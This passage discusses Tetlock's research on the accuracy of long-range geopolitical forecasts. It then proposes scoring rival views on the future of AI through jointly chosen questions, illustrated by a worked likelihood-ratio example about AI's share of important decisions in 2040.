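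Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and 65% of all the answers were zero. Some comparisons were easy, such as whether Sweden was less likely than Pakistan to test a nuclear bomb. They also extrapolated the decline in accuracy and found that, after a little over 50 years, forecasts about borders would be no better than always answering 50%. AI is harder to forecast than nuclear weapons or borders because it changes quickly and has no comparable history.

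The results show that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, so it is worth scoring the forecasts of both sides in the AI dispute. But the results don't show that anyone can judge the shape of a distribution for 2150. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival schools choose questions together and say in advance how much each possible answer would change their minds. To offset bias, each side can also pick questions that it expects the other to get wrong.

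Someone who expects a few distinct outcomes might give a 10% chance that in 2040, in at least half of all countries, people will make between a fifth and four fifths of important decisions and AI will make the rest. Someone who expects a continuum might give it 60%. If it happened, that would favor the continuum view by 6 to 1. If it didn't, that would favor the distinct-outcomes view by 2.25 to 1. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on which decisions count as important, and they would need several more questions about events with different causes.
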